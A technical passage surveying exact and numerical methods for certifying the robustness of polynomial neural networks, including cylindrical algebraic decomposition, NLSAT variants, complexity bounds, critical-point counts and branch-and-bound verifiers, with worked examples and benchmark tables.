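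The method still needs the leading coefficients of the polynomials that bound the cell, and it sometimes needs an extra resultant to replace one it has removed. In the tests, it could omit the leading coefficient for 307,822 of about 1.14 million polynomials, or 27%. When it could not, the reason was usually that the cell was unbounded in some direction.

The number of solved problems hardly changed. With one way of choosing resultants, the new version solved 16 problems that the old one didn't, but failed on 20 that the old one solved. With another, it gained 18 and lost 16. Coefficients take almost no time to compute, so omitting them saves little time directly. It would save none in the running example, because the leading coefficient of g is the constant −3.

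### Changing the variable order during the search

NLSAT normally fixes the variable order before the search starts. *DNLSAT* (Wang, 2024) changes the order during the search. Each variable has an activity score that rises whenever the variable takes part in a conflict, and recent conflicts count more. The solver assigns the variables with the highest scores first. The idea comes from solvers for propositional logic.

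Changing the variable order during the search lets the solver turn early to the variables that cause trouble, but it makes some explanations temporarily unusable. The solver can evaluate an explanation that refers to "the first root of p in x₂" only when every other variable in p has a value, and a new order may assign x₂ before them. Wang's program, dnlsat, periodically deletes explanations that have not helped recently. The usual termination argument assumes a fixed order, so a solver that changes the order needs a separate argument.

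Wang found that, with 20 minutes per problem, the best activity-based orders solved more problems than the fixed one. Dnlsat, which is built on Z3, solved 50 more satisfiable problems than Z3 and 21 fewer unsatisfiable ones. For certification, dynamic ordering therefore looks more useful for finding counterexamples than for proving that none exists. Results also varied by application. Dnlsat solved 597 of 821 problems about loop termination, compared with 318 for Z3, but it solved 98 fewer than Z3 among problems about systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching.

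### Cheaper methods that run first

Most solvers try fast, incomplete methods before CAD. SMT-RAT's NLSAT first tries three of them to explain a conflict and constructs a cell only if they all fail. Because these methods are sound, proofs that use them are still valid.

Interval propagation uses each constraint to narrow the ranges of the variables. Take the two-input network with ε = 0.6, so x₁ runs from 0.4 to 1.6 and x₂ from −0.6 to 0.6. A counterexample must satisfy

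8x₁² + 6x₁ ≤ 3x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 2x₂.

The terms on the right are at most 1.08, 1.92 and 1.2, which add up to 4.2, so x₁ can be at most about 0.441. With this smaller range, the right side is at most about 2.81. But the left side is at least 3.68, its value at x₁ = 0.4, which proves without any projection that no counterexample exists.

The method can also get stuck. With x and y between −1 and 1, it cannot narrow either range for x² − 2xy + y² + 0.01 ≤ 0, although the left side equals (x − y)² + 0.01, which is always positive.

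Incremental linearization replaces every product with a new variable and solves the resulting linear problem. If the linear problem has no solution, neither does the original. If it has one, the solver checks whether the new variables equal the products. For instance, a candidate might have x = 1 but assign 0 to x². The solver then adds a linear inequality that always holds and rules out this candidate, such as x² ≥ 2x − 1, and tries again. Linear problems are much easier to solve, but the process may never reach an answer. Solvers such as cvc5 combine incremental linearization with a complete method.

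*PolyARBerNN* (Fatnassi and Shoukry, 2022) instead bounds a polynomial by its Bernstein coefficients. Any polynomial can be written in Bernstein form on a box, and its values there lie between the smallest and largest coefficients. For example, x² − 2x + 1.5 has the coefficients 1.5, −0.5 and 1.5 on the interval from 0 to 2. The lower bound is therefore −0.5, which is better than the −2.5 from interval arithmetic but still negative. After a split at x = 1, the coefficients are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 on the left and 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 on the right. They are all positive, so the polynomial is positive on the whole interval.

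PolyARBerNN discards every part of the box where these bounds show that a constraint must fail. Where the bounds are inconclusive, a small neural network selects whether to split the region or to bound the polynomial from above or below by a convex quadratic. Once the remaining regions are small enough, Z3 or Yices searches them exactly. The neural network never determines whether a region is free of solutions, so it affects only the speed.

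In the 2022 tests, PolyARBerNN was faster than a Bernstein-based library for the theorem prover PVS on all seven problems. The time fell from 15 seconds to 0.03 on the hardest problem, but only from 0.03 seconds to 0.025 on the easiest. On ten constraints with 200 variables and order 30, PolyARBerNN took about 20 seconds. Fatnassi and Shoukry report this as a 200-fold speed-up over the versions of Z3 and Yices they tested, which had a one-hour time limit.

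None of the test problems was a neural network. The polynomials with 200 variables must have been sparse, because a dense one would have too many terms to write down, whereas the expanded margins of trained networks are usually dense. Bernstein bounds are most promising when the margin stays well above zero throughout the region, because a margin close to zero may leave many small boxes for the exact solver.

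### Which solver to try on a network

Wang also compared dnlsat with the main SMT solvers on 12,134 problems from SMT-LIB, the standard benchmark library. The solver versions date from 2024 or earlier.

| Solver | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 | 5,475 | 5,809 | 11,284 |
| Yices 2 | 5,372 | 5,612 | 10,984 |
| dnlsat | 5,619 | 5,358 | 10,977 |
| Z3 | 5,569 | 5,379 | 10,948 |

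The lead of cvc5 depends on the loop-termination problems, of which it solved 775, compared with 382 for Yices 2 and 318 for Z3. Without these problems, cvc5's total is slightly below those of the other two.

The library is also a poor guide to neural networks. More than half of the problems (7,006) come from one project on automated theorem proving, and all four solvers solve nearly all of these. About 30% come from verifying programs and physical systems. Babatunde and colleagues list the applications of the problem families that make up 94% of the library, and neural networks are not among them.

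The structure of a problem may be a better guide to choosing a solver than its origin. *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* compares its method with an NLSAT solver that uses only cell construction. The 274 problems that only the covering method solved had a higher average maximum degree (8.2 versus 2.6) and fewer clauses (about 320 versus about 1,635) than the 248 that only NLSAT solved.

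A query for one margin in the expanded encoding has a high degree and no "or", so it resembles the first group, and a covering solver such as cvc5 is a reasonable first choice. A network with many ReLU units, or a query that combines many classes, is closer to the second group, so Z3 or Yices 2 suits it better. For a network with two or three inputs, a computer algebra system can return a formula for the certified radius, which an ordinary SMT query cannot. No benchmark settles the choice for networks, so it is worth running a covering solver and an NLSAT solver in parallel and taking the first answer.

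## Estimating the cost for a given network

A few numbers give a good idea of whether an exact solver will finish on a given network. The main ones are the number of inputs that can vary and the degree of the margin polynomial, and anyone can read them all off the network before running the solver.

### The general bound

England and colleagues give (2dm)^(2^O(n)) as the worst-case order of CAD's cost for m polynomials in n variables, where d is the highest degree in any one variable. O(n) stands for at most a fixed multiple of n. Behind this expression is a bound on the number of cells. For McCallum's projection, its leading term is

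(2d)^(2^n − 1) · m^(2^n − 1) · 2^(2^(n−1) − 1).

With two variables, this equals 16d³m³. Several polynomials may count as one if their product has degree at most d in each variable. The polynomials for the four sides of the box therefore count as one, so the two-input network has m = 2 and d = 2. The formula gives 1,024 cells, while the actual decomposition has 137.

When n is fixed, the expression is polynomial in m and d, but the power rises quickly with n. Doubling the degree multiplies the expression by 8 for two inputs, by 128 for three and by 32,768 for four. Each extra squaring layer doubles the degree and so multiplies the expression by the same factor, which makes it grow exponentially with depth.

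For two inputs and a box, a direct count is more accurate. Let g have total degree D. Its discriminant is zero where g and its derivative, which have degrees D and D − 1, are both zero, so the discriminant has degree at most D(D − 1). The resultants with the top and bottom sides have degree at most D each, and the left and right sides add two more values. In total, there are at most D² + D + 2 critical values of x₁, with at most 2D + 5 cells above each base cell.

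| Squaring layers | Degree of g | Critical values, at most | Cells, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 153 |
| 2 | 4 | 22 | 585 |
| 3 | 8 | 74 | 3,129 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,058 | 146,073 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,049,602 | about 4.3 billion |

The polynomials' coefficients also get longer. Each coefficient of the discriminant is a sum of products of 2D − 2 coefficients of g. With three squaring layers, the coefficients of g have 360 bits and those of the discriminant can have about 5,000. With ten layers, the discriminant's coefficients can have about 100 million bits. A full CAD is therefore reasonable for a two-input network with three squaring layers but not for one with ten.

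### What the lower bounds cover

*Recent Developments in Real Quantifier Elimination and Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2024) notes that almost half a century of improvements has let CAD solve many more problems without changing its fundamental complexity. Two lower bounds explain why. In 1988 Davenport and Heintz proved that the degrees can grow doubly exponentially, and in 2007 Brown and Davenport proved the same for the number of polynomials. The polynomials in their examples are simple, and all but two are linear.

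Davenport and England (2016), in *Need Polynomial Systems be Doubly-exponential?*, explain the construction that both proofs use. Suppose a formula states that x = f(y). The obvious way to state x = f(f(y)) is to write "there is a z with x = f(z) and z = f(y)", which uses the original formula twice. Repeating this doubles the length each time. The following version uses the original formula only once:

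there is a z such that, for all a and b, if (a = x and b = z) or (a = z and b = y), then a = f(b).

Each repetition adds three variables and doubles the number of times f is applied. After ten repetitions, a short formula with 30 extra variables describes f applied 1,024 times. If f is quadratic, the result has degree 2^1024. Even the shortest equivalent formula without "there is" or "for all" can be enormous.

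In effect, the short formula describes a network with exponentially many layers, which is possible only because its quantifiers alternate between "there is" and "for all". A certification query uses only "there is", because it tests whether a counterexample exists, and its layered encoding needs at least one equation per layer.

The lower bounds still apply to CAD, because decomposing the same polynomials in the same variable order takes the same amount of work whatever the question. But they do not show that deciding an existential question must take doubly exponential time. Basu (2014), in *Algorithms in Real Algebraic Geometry*, explains that the double exponential is unavoidable only in the number of quantifier alternations. One algorithm decides existential questions about s polynomials of degree d in n variables in about s^(n+1) · d^O(n) steps, which is singly exponential in n.

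Exact verification of polynomial networks belongs to the class ∃ℝ, which was already known to lie within PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) proves that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a class inside PSPACE built from repeated counting of solutions. The proof, which ChatGPT wrote almost entirely, handles exponentially large numbers without writing them out, but it does not provide a faster solver. OpenAI released a similar proof about a week after Meiburg's was finished.

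### Singly exponential algorithms in practice

The faster algorithms look for critical points. As a plane sweeps across space, it first touches each separate piece of a smooth, closed surface g = 0 at a point of tangency, where g and all but one of its partial derivatives are zero. After a suitable change of coordinates, these equations have at most D(D − 1)^(n−1) solutions, which include a point on every piece. Surfaces that are unbounded or have singular points, such as a sharp tip or a self-crossing, need extra steps.

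In 2015, *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning* reported that singly exponential methods had generally not been implemented, apart from some work on existential questions. *Computing points in connected components defined by a real inequation* (Berthomieu, Gillot and Safey El Din, 2026) describes a practical implementation for a restricted case, finding a point in every connected piece of the set where one polynomial is nonzero. The paper compares this program with Maple's CAD-based function on random dense polynomials of degree 4, with a limit of 25 days per run.

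| Variables | CAD in Maple (seconds) | Critical points (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11,000 | 3 |
| 5 | no result | 10 |
| 6 | no result | 120 |
| 7 | no result | 8,800 |
| 8 | no result | 1,800,000 |
| 9 | no result | no result |

With four variables, the CAD function returned 20,607 sample points and the new program returned 13. The new program raises the limit from four variables to eight, though the eight-variable case took about three weeks and involved solving a system of degree 4 · 3⁷ = 8,748.

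The program cannot yet be used for certification, because it accepts only a single polynomial and a query also has a region. Multiplying g by the polynomials for the sides of the region would give a single polynomial, but its zero set is singular wherever two factors vanish together, and the program requires a smooth zero set. Berthomieu and colleagues plan a second part without this requirement. Their algorithm is also probabilistic and may miss a piece, with a small probability that the user can set. The missed piece could be the one that contains the counterexamples.

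The same experiments included an SMT solver in Maple, which in most of the degree-4 cases took at most a second to find a point where the polynomial was positive. Such points are easy to find for a random polynomial. To certify a property, however, the solver must show that no counterexample exists.

### Degree growth over several projections

With more than two inputs, projection takes discriminants of discriminants. Applying the limit D(D − 1) repeatedly gives the following degrees:

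| Degree of g | After one projection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 870 |
| 4 | 12 | 132 | 17,292 |
| 8 | 56 | 3,080 | 9,483,320 |

Degree 2 is the exception because 2 · 1 = 2. In the experiments of Berthomieu and colleagues, Maple's CAD function could not handle five variables at degree 4, but it took one second on a random quadratic in 100 variables and returned four points. The critical-point program took 1,200 seconds on the same quadratic.

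A network with one squaring layer has margins that are quadratic in the inputs, however wide the layer is. But certification also requires an input region, and the polynomials that define its sides add resultants to the projection step.

Suppose g is quadratic in three inputs and R is a box. Removing x₃ gives three quadratics: the discriminant of g and its restrictions to the two faces where x₃ is constant. Removing x₂ from these gives three discriminants, six restrictions to the faces where x₂ is constant, and three resultants between pairs, for a total of 12 polynomials. In general, removing a variable from q polynomials gives 3q + q(q − 1)/2 polynomials.

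A ball has no flat faces and adds only one quadratic to g. For a ball, each projection turns q polynomials into q + q(q − 1)/2. The table gives the number of polynomials left in x₁ for a quadratic margin. It excludes the two sides of the box that involve only x₁.

| Inputs | Box | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 102 | 21 |
| 5 | 5,457 | 231 |
| 6 | 14,903,067 | 26,796 |

The number of polynomials roughly squares at each step, even though g is as simple as a nonlinear margin can be. The ball gives fewer polynomials, but their degrees are higher because the resultant of g and the sphere already has degree 4.

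For the box, the degrees stay low a little longer. With three inputs, all 12 polynomials have degree at most 2 after factoring. The resultant of the discriminant with either face restriction is the square of a quadratic. The restrictions to the top and bottom faces differ by a linear polynomial, so their resultant has degree 2. With four inputs, some pairs have no such relationship, and their resultants have degree 4.

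Factors like these are common. *Iterated Resultants and Rational Functions in Real Quantifier Elimination* (2023) discusses three polynomials of total degree d, from which two rounds of resultants remove two variables. The result typically has degree d⁴, but a factor of degree d³ is enough to mark the points where all three polynomials vanish together. The other factor marks places where two separate crossings lie one above the other, which a full CAD may also need. In one of the paper's examples, a resultant of degree 174 is the product of one polynomial of degree 58 and the square of another of degree 58. Programs already benefit from factoring, but the paper does not establish that this reduces the worst-case growth.

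### Hidden units and equations

CAD's running time is doubly exponential in the number of variables, but each extra variable in the layered encoding comes with an equation that CAD can use to skip work. The equation is an equational constraint, meaning that every solution of the query must satisfy it. Other polynomials matter only where the equation holds, so projection can leave out the resultants between those polynomials. Lifting can then ignore every cell on which the equation fails.

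England and colleagues illustrate the savings with a system of four equations and two inequalities in five variables. A CAD that ignores the equations has 1,118,205 cells. Using one equation reduces the count to between 3,023 and 48,299, depending on which equation is used. Using equations at four of the five levels reduces it to 113 cells, which take less than a second to compute.

They also prove that equations for ℓ different variables reduce the exponent on m from about 2^n to about 2^(n−ℓ). A layered encoding with n inputs and H hidden units has n + H variables and H equations, so the exponent depends only on the number of inputs. Extending the saving to the degrees requires additional algebra, and both results require that no equation has a factor free of the variable being removed. An equation such as y = u² meets this condition because y has the constant coefficient 1.

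If the inputs come first in the variable order, projection removes the hidden units first, starting with the last layer. Each removal only substitutes u² for y, as in the two-input network, so the layered encoding takes little more computation than the expanded one.

A projection that does not treat the equations specially may produce extra polynomials. If a query has several margins, the projection forms the resultants between them as soon as it removes the first hidden unit, and these produce more polynomials at later steps. In deeper networks, it also adds discriminants of the margin with respect to hidden units in earlier layers. Substituting before calling the solver avoids both sets of extra polynomials, if the expanded polynomial is short enough to write down.

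The reverse order is worse because it can produce polynomials of higher degree. Suppose projection removes x₂ from the equations y₁ = (x₁ + 2x₂)² and y₂ = (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)² before it removes the hidden units. Neither equation is solved for x₂, and their resultant has degree 4 in x₁, whereas all the polynomials from the other order were quadratic.

### The order of the inputs

The number of cells also depends on the order in which projection removes the inputs. For the two-input network, removing x₂ first gave 137 cells in the full decomposition. Removing x₁ first gives the discriminant 100x₂² − 40x₂ + 36, which has no real roots, so there are six critical values instead of eight, and 109 cells.

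The difference between variable orders can be far greater. *Recent Advances in Real Geometric Reasoning* describes problems from Brown and Davenport that need doubly exponentially many cells in one order but only a constant number in another. They also give an example that needs doubly exponentially many cells in every order.

There are several rules of thumb for choosing an order. Brown's rule takes almost no computation because it uses simple properties of the input, starting with the degree of each variable. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition* (2018) describes two more thorough rules, sotd and ndrr, which compute the full projection for every permitted order. Sotd selects the order with the lowest sum of degrees over all the terms, while ndrr selects the order with the fewest real roots in the last remaining variable. For the two-input network, ndrr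 would find the better order. *New heuristic to choose a cylindrical algebraic decomposition variable ordering* (del Río and England, 2022) derives rules that need less computation from the complexity analysis of CAD.

For a trained network, the quick rules would correctly remove the last layer of hidden units first, because these units appear only to the first power in the margin. But they do little to distinguish the inputs, which usually appear in the margin with the same degree and in similar terms. The thorough rules can distinguish the inputs, but eight inputs have 40,320 possible orders. Trying every order is practical with two or three inputs.

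### Networks with a narrow first layer

Some networks with many inputs depend on only a few combinations of them. Suppose the first layer has h units, with h smaller than n. The rest of the network receives only the weighted sums

t = Wx + b,

where W is the h-by-n matrix of first-layer weights and b contains the constants. The margin is therefore g(x) = p(t) for some polynomial p in h variables, with the same degree as g. If each unit multiplies two weighted sums, up to 2h combinations are necessary instead of h.

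Certifying g on R is the same as certifying p on the set of all t that come from inputs in R. Certifying a network with 784 inputs and two squaring units in its first layer is thus a problem in two variables, however many layers follow. A narrow layer later in the network helps less, because the earlier layers map R to a curved and complicated set.

However, the new region can have many faces. The image of a box under a linear map is a zonotope, a polygon or polyhedron that is a sum of line segments, one for each input. For h = 2, each input can contribute a pair of parallel edges, so a 784-dimensional box can become a polygon with 1,568 edges. For h = 3, each pair of inputs can contribute two opposite faces, for a total of 784 · 783 = 613,872. For h = 4, there can be about 160 million three-dimensional faces.

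With two units, this is manageable. Vertical lines through the corners cut the polygon into at most 1,567 strips, each with one upper and one lower edge. If p has degree 4, a full CAD of each strip has at most 611 cells, so the whole polygon needs fewer than a million cells.

With three or more units, a simple option is to enclose the zonotope in a box by computing the smallest and largest value of each weighted sum. This method is sound because the box contains every t that the network can produce, but incomplete because the box usually contains other points too.

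The two-input network shows how much this can lose. Its margin is v² − u² − 1, where u = x₁ + 2x₂ and v = 3x₁ + x₂ + 1. For ε = 0.5, u lies between −0.5 and 2.5, and v lies between 2 and 6. The enclosing box contains the point u = 2.5, v = 2, where the margin is −3.25. But only the input (−0.1, 1.3) produces these values, and it lies outside R. In fact, u reaches 2.5 only at the corner of R where v is 6. For general ε, the lowest margin in the enclosing box is

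7ε² − 38ε + 14,

which is positive up to ε ≈ 0.398. The exact limit for this network is about 0.653.

A solver can also add faces only as needed. For any particular t, linear programming either finds an input in the original box that produces t or returns a linear inequality that excludes t. In the second case, the solver adds the inequality and continues. The number of inequalities needed depends on how close the margin comes to zero near the edge of the zonotope.

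A Euclidean ball avoids the problem entirely. If the rows of W are independent, the image of the ball of radius ε around x₀ is the ellipsoid

(t − t₀)ᵀ (WWᵀ)⁻¹ (t − t₀) ≤ ε², where t₀ = Wx₀ + b.

A Euclidean ball around a data point takes one quadratic inequality to describe, whether the network has ten inputs or 150,528. Requiring every pixel value to stay between black and white would add two linear inequalities per input.

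### How ReLU networks compare

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions on which it is linear. Within each region, the margin is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so linear programming can find its minimum. The boundaries between regions are flat, so the calculation doesn't need discriminants or algebraic numbers.

The difficulty is the number of regions, which can be on the order of w^(sn) for a network with n inputs and s hidden layers of w units each (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*). This is singly exponential in the number of inputs. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, verification time is polynomial in the number of units when everything else is fixed.

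Froese and colleagues also prove that checking every region is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Even for a ReLU network with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow.

A ReLU network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units can create 5,051 regions. If the units square their inputs instead, the margin is a single quadratic however many units there are, and its decomposition over a box has at most 153 cells. A polynomial network can therefore be easier to certify than a ReLU network when there are very few inputs. As the number of inputs grows, ReLU networks become the easier ones, because the computation CAD needs is doubly exponential in that number.

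### A checklist

Five quantities are worth working out before a run:

1. **Inputs.** Count the independent directions in which R lets the input vary. If R allows only changes of brightness and contrast to a photograph, there are two, however many pixels it has. For a full CAD of a dense margin, two or three are promising and five are usually too many.
2. **Degree.** Multiply the degrees of the activations, layer by layer. Degree 2 is much easier than anything higher.
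3. **Depth.** Even with two inputs, each extra squaring layer multiplies the number of cells by up to about 8 and makes the coefficients longer.
4. **First-layer width.** If it is smaller than the number of free inputs, rewrite the margin in terms of the first layer's weighted sums.
5. **Faces.** Count them after any rewriting. If the application allows it, choose a ball instead of a box.

The table applies the checklist to five networks with squaring activations, assuming one margin per query.

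| Network and region | Variables | Degree | Boundary of the region | Outlook for a full CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, three squaring layers, box | 2 | 8 | 4 edges | feasible, at most 3,129 cells |
| 784 inputs, 2 units in the first of two squaring layers, ball | 2 | 4 | 1 ellipse | feasible, at most 585 cells |
| The same network, box | 2 | 4 | up to 1,568 edges | feasible in strips, under a million cells |
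| 784 inputs, 3 units in the first of two squaring layers, box | 3 | 4 | up to 613,872 faces | needs an enclosure or faces added on demand |
| 10 inputs, three squaring layers of 10 units, box | 10 | 8 | 20 faces | out of reach |

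## What has been certified on polynomial networks, and by which methods

The two studies that deal most directly with trained polynomial networks use numerical methods instead of CAD, NLSAT or coverings. Alexandr and colleagues compute the distance from a test input to the nearest change of prediction, and tested this on networks with eight inputs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compute lower bounds on the margin over smaller and smaller boxes, for images with up to 27,648 inputs. Teuber and colleagues come closest to running NLSAT on a trained network, with a solver that calls Z3 on pieces of ReLU networks. Estimates of how CAD would perform on a trained polynomial network therefore rest on cell counts and on tests with other polynomials.

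### The distance to the nearest change of prediction

Let x₀ be the test input and g a margin polynomial. The shortest line from x₀ to the boundary g = 0 meets it at a right angle, provided the boundary is smooth there. In equations,

x − x₀ + μ∇g(x) = 0 and g(x) = 0,

where ∇g is the vector of partial derivatives of g and μ is an extra unknown. This gives n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. The solutions are called critical points, and some of them are farther away than the nearest boundary point, so a program has to find them all and keep the closest real one. If its distance from x₀ exceeds ε for every margin polynomial, the prediction holds on the whole ball of radius ε.

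For the two-input network and x₀ = (1, 0), the first condition consists of two equations that are linear in x₁ and x₂ once μ is fixed. Solving them and substituting the result into g = 0 leaves a single equation:

5000μ⁴ − 1000μ³ − 300μ² + 110μ − 7 = 0.

Two of its four roots are real. The root μ ≈ 0.0885 gives the boundary point (0.228, −0.464), at a distance of about 0.901. The other, μ ≈ −0.299, gives (−0.747, 0.054), at a distance of about 1.75. The network therefore predicts class 2 on the whole ball of radius 0.9 around (1, 0).

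Larger systems do not usually reduce to one equation so easily. Alexandr and colleagues solve them by homotopy continuation, which starts from a system with known solutions and gradually deforms it into the target system. In their example, x³ − 1 = 0 turns into x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, and the three cube roots of 1 move to 2 and 1 ± i√3. At each small step, the program extrapolates every solution along its path and then corrects it with Newton's method. It multiplies the starting system by a random complex number so that, with probability 1, the paths do not collide. It has to follow complex solutions as well as real ones because a path can start at a complex number and end at a real one.

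### How many critical points there are

The work depends on the number of paths. The number of complex critical points is the same for all typical test inputs and is called the Euclidean distance degree of the boundary. It is 4 for the two-input network.

For a network with one layer of h squaring units, the degree is 2·min(n, h). Rotating the coordinates removes the products of different variables from g, and each coordinate of x is then a simple fraction in μ. Substituting these fractions into g = 0 and clearing the denominators gives one equation of degree 2n. If h is smaller than n, the margin changes in only h directions, and the equation has degree 2h.

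For a deeper network, let D be the degree of the margin. If every hidden layer has at least n units, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the Euclidean distance degree for typical weights is

D · (1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹).

The formula gives the following values for networks with wide squaring layers:

| Inputs | Squaring layers | Degree of the margin | Euclidean distance degree |
|---|---|---|---|
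| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 784 | 1 | 2 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 118,096 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 376,633,664 |

This growth is singly exponential in the number of inputs, so it is much slower than CAD's. It still puts the last network in the table far beyond the sizes that Alexandr and colleagues tested.

Narrow layers reduce the degree. With three inputs and two squaring layers, the formula gives a degree of 52, but the computed degree is 36 when the second layer has only two units. If all layers after the first have a single unit, the boundary splits into separate surfaces of low degree. A two-input network with squaring layers of 2, 1 and 1 units has degree 16 instead of 64.

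Most of the tracked paths end at complex solutions, which are useless for certification. For random networks with one input and one extremely wide hidden layer of degree d, the expected number of real critical points is d/√(2d − 1). With d = 50, that is about 5 out of 50.

### Results on trained networks

Alexandr and colleagues tested whether their program ever certifies a network that has a counterexample. They trained networks on random points with random labels. Each network had eight inputs, two classes, a hidden width of 6 or 10, and either squares or cubes as activations. For half of the 160 test cases, they also chose a second point in the outer 2% of the ball's radius and trained the network to misclassify it.

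The program reported a counterexample in all 80 cases with a planted one. Of the other 80 cases, it certified 46 and refuted 34. Each case took 0.03 to 0.06 seconds for networks with squares and 4.4 to 5.9 seconds for networks with cubes. The test is a good check for false certificates, but eight inputs with random labels are far from a practical classification problem.

The answers also depend on floating-point arithmetic. The program treats a solution as real if its imaginary part is below a chosen tolerance. If it wrongly classifies the nearest real solution as non-real, or fails to follow the path to that solution, it overestimates the distance and may certify a ball that contains a counterexample.

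Sharp points on the boundary cause a different problem. For example, the margin polynomial x₁³ − x₂² has a boundary with a cusp at the origin. For the test input (−1, 0), the origin is the nearest boundary point, at distance 1. But both partial derivatives of the polynomial are zero there, so the origin doesn't satisfy the equations. The equations have no real solution in this case, and the algorithm would certify a ball of any radius. Training is very unlikely to produce an exact cusp, but CAD would handle one correctly.

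### Architectures and training that lower the degree

Alexandr and colleagues also studied attention modules, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in a text. Their version leaves out softmax, so its outputs are cubic polynomials in the inputs. They computed Euclidean distance degrees for modules of various sizes with random weights. The table compares the highest value they found with the value for a typical cubic polynomial in the same number of variables.

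| Inputs | Highest degree found | Typical cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 45 |
| 6 | 143 | 189 |
| 8 | 479 | 765 |
| 9 | 895 | 1,533 |
| 10 | 1,155 | 3,069 |

The smallest modules are much simpler. Some with ten inputs have degree 7 or 12, because their weights make the boundary depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. These results describe how difficult the equations are. The researchers did not certify a trained attention module.

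Training can also aim for a simpler boundary. The boundary of a two-input network with one squaring layer is a conic section. Its Euclidean distance degree is 4 for an ellipse or hyperbola, 3 for a parabola, and 2 for a circle or a pair of crossing lines. A pair of lines occurs when a certain determinant of the coefficients is zero, so Alexandr and colleagues added the square of this determinant to the training objective. They trained on XOR data, where the class depends on whether the two inputs have the same sign. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the boundary moved towards the two lines x₁x₂ = 0, and they report that the degree fell from 4 to 2.

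The degree falls only if the determinant is exactly zero. A trained network whose determinant is only close to zero still has four critical points, though two of them may be easy to rule out. The weights that lower the degree are completely described only for a single squaring layer, where the degree is already low. A similar penalty would be more useful for deep networks, but it would first need a formula for those networks.

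### Lower bounds over smaller and smaller boxes

Abad Rocamora and colleagues published their method, VPN, in 2022. VPN minimises a margin g over a box by branch and bound. It first computes a lower bound on g over the box. If the bound is positive, the box needs no more work. Otherwise, VPN searches for a counterexample by gradient descent on g. If it finds none, it halves the box along its widest side and repeats the process on each half.

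Everything depends on the quality of the lower bound. For a box with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, VPN replaces g by

g(x) + α · Σ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(xᵢ − uᵢ).

Each product is zero or negative inside the box, so the new function never exceeds g there. The new function is also convex if α is at least half the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of g. Following the slope of a convex function downhill leads to its global minimum.

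For the two-input network, that eigenvalue is about −6.18, so α = 3.1 works. On the box with ε = 0.5, the convex function has its minimum at the corner (0.5, −0.5), where the added term is zero. The lower bound of 2.75 is therefore the true minimum of g, and the program can stop without splitting the box. Interval arithmetic, applied layer by layer, gives a lower bound of 9 on the class 2 score and an upper bound of 50.5 on the class 1 score, so its lower bound on the margin is far weaker, at −41.5.

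The researchers compared VPN with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that can find the global minimum of a quadratic polynomial. They used networks of degree 2 with 16 hidden units and the first 1,000 test images from each of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (photographs) and STL10 (larger photographs). The networks correctly classified 961 MNIST images, 460 CIFAR-10 images and 362 STL10 images. VPN had 60 seconds for each comparison between two classes.

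| Dataset and inputs | ε | Images certified, VPN | Images certified, Gurobi | Average seconds, VPN | Average seconds, Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 | 0.013 | 890 | 890 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| MNIST, 784 | 0.06 | 155 | 162 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 | 1/255 | 277 | 277 | 1.0 | 250 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 | 4/255 | 28 | 31 | 0.9 | 88 |
| STL10, 27,648 | 1/255 | 113 | out of memory | 3.6 | – |

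VPN was faster than Gurobi in every case, but it ran out of time on a few images, 16 of them on MNIST with ε = 0.06. Gurobi settled every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image. Gurobi needs the full matrix of quadratic coefficients, which has about 764 million entries for STL10, while VPN works directly with the much smaller weight matrices.

VPN also did well on convolutional networks of degree 4. For MNIST with ε = 0.026, it certified 92.9% of images. An attack failed to find a counterexample for 94.8%, which is an upper bound on the share that can be certified. Interval arithmetic alone certified no images.

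VPN certified almost no images at higher degrees. In these networks, each layer multiplies the previous result by a weighted sum of the original inputs, so the degree rises by only one per layer. On MNIST, VPN certified 88.0% of images for a degree-5 network with 81 hidden units, close to the upper limit of 91.1%. For two degree-8 networks, it certified 0.0% and 0.6%, although the limits were 80.2% and 91.6%. The researchers attribute this to VPN's use of interval arithmetic to bound the Hessian, because the errors accumulate from layer to layer. β-CROWN, a leading verifier for ReLU networks, certified between 62% and 77% of images on networks with similar numbers of weights.

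Later work still uses bounds. Kern and colleagues used proven bounds to prevent overflows in encrypted networks, and PolyARBerNN uses Bernstein coefficients to discard parts of a box. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) applies Bernstein polynomials to ReLU networks. It encloses each ReLU between two polynomials and passes these through the layers. This took less than two minutes for networks with more than 1,000 units. A polynomial network would not need the enclosing step, but its degree would still grow with depth.

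### Sum-of-squares certificates

A polynomial that is a sum of squares can never be negative. This gives a way to prove that g is positive on a region described by h₁ ≥ 0, …, hₘ ≥ 0. It is enough to find a positive constant δ and sums of squares σ₀, …, σₘ with

g = δ + σ₀ + σ₁h₁ + … + σₘhₘ.

Inside the region, every term after δ is at least zero, so g is at least δ.

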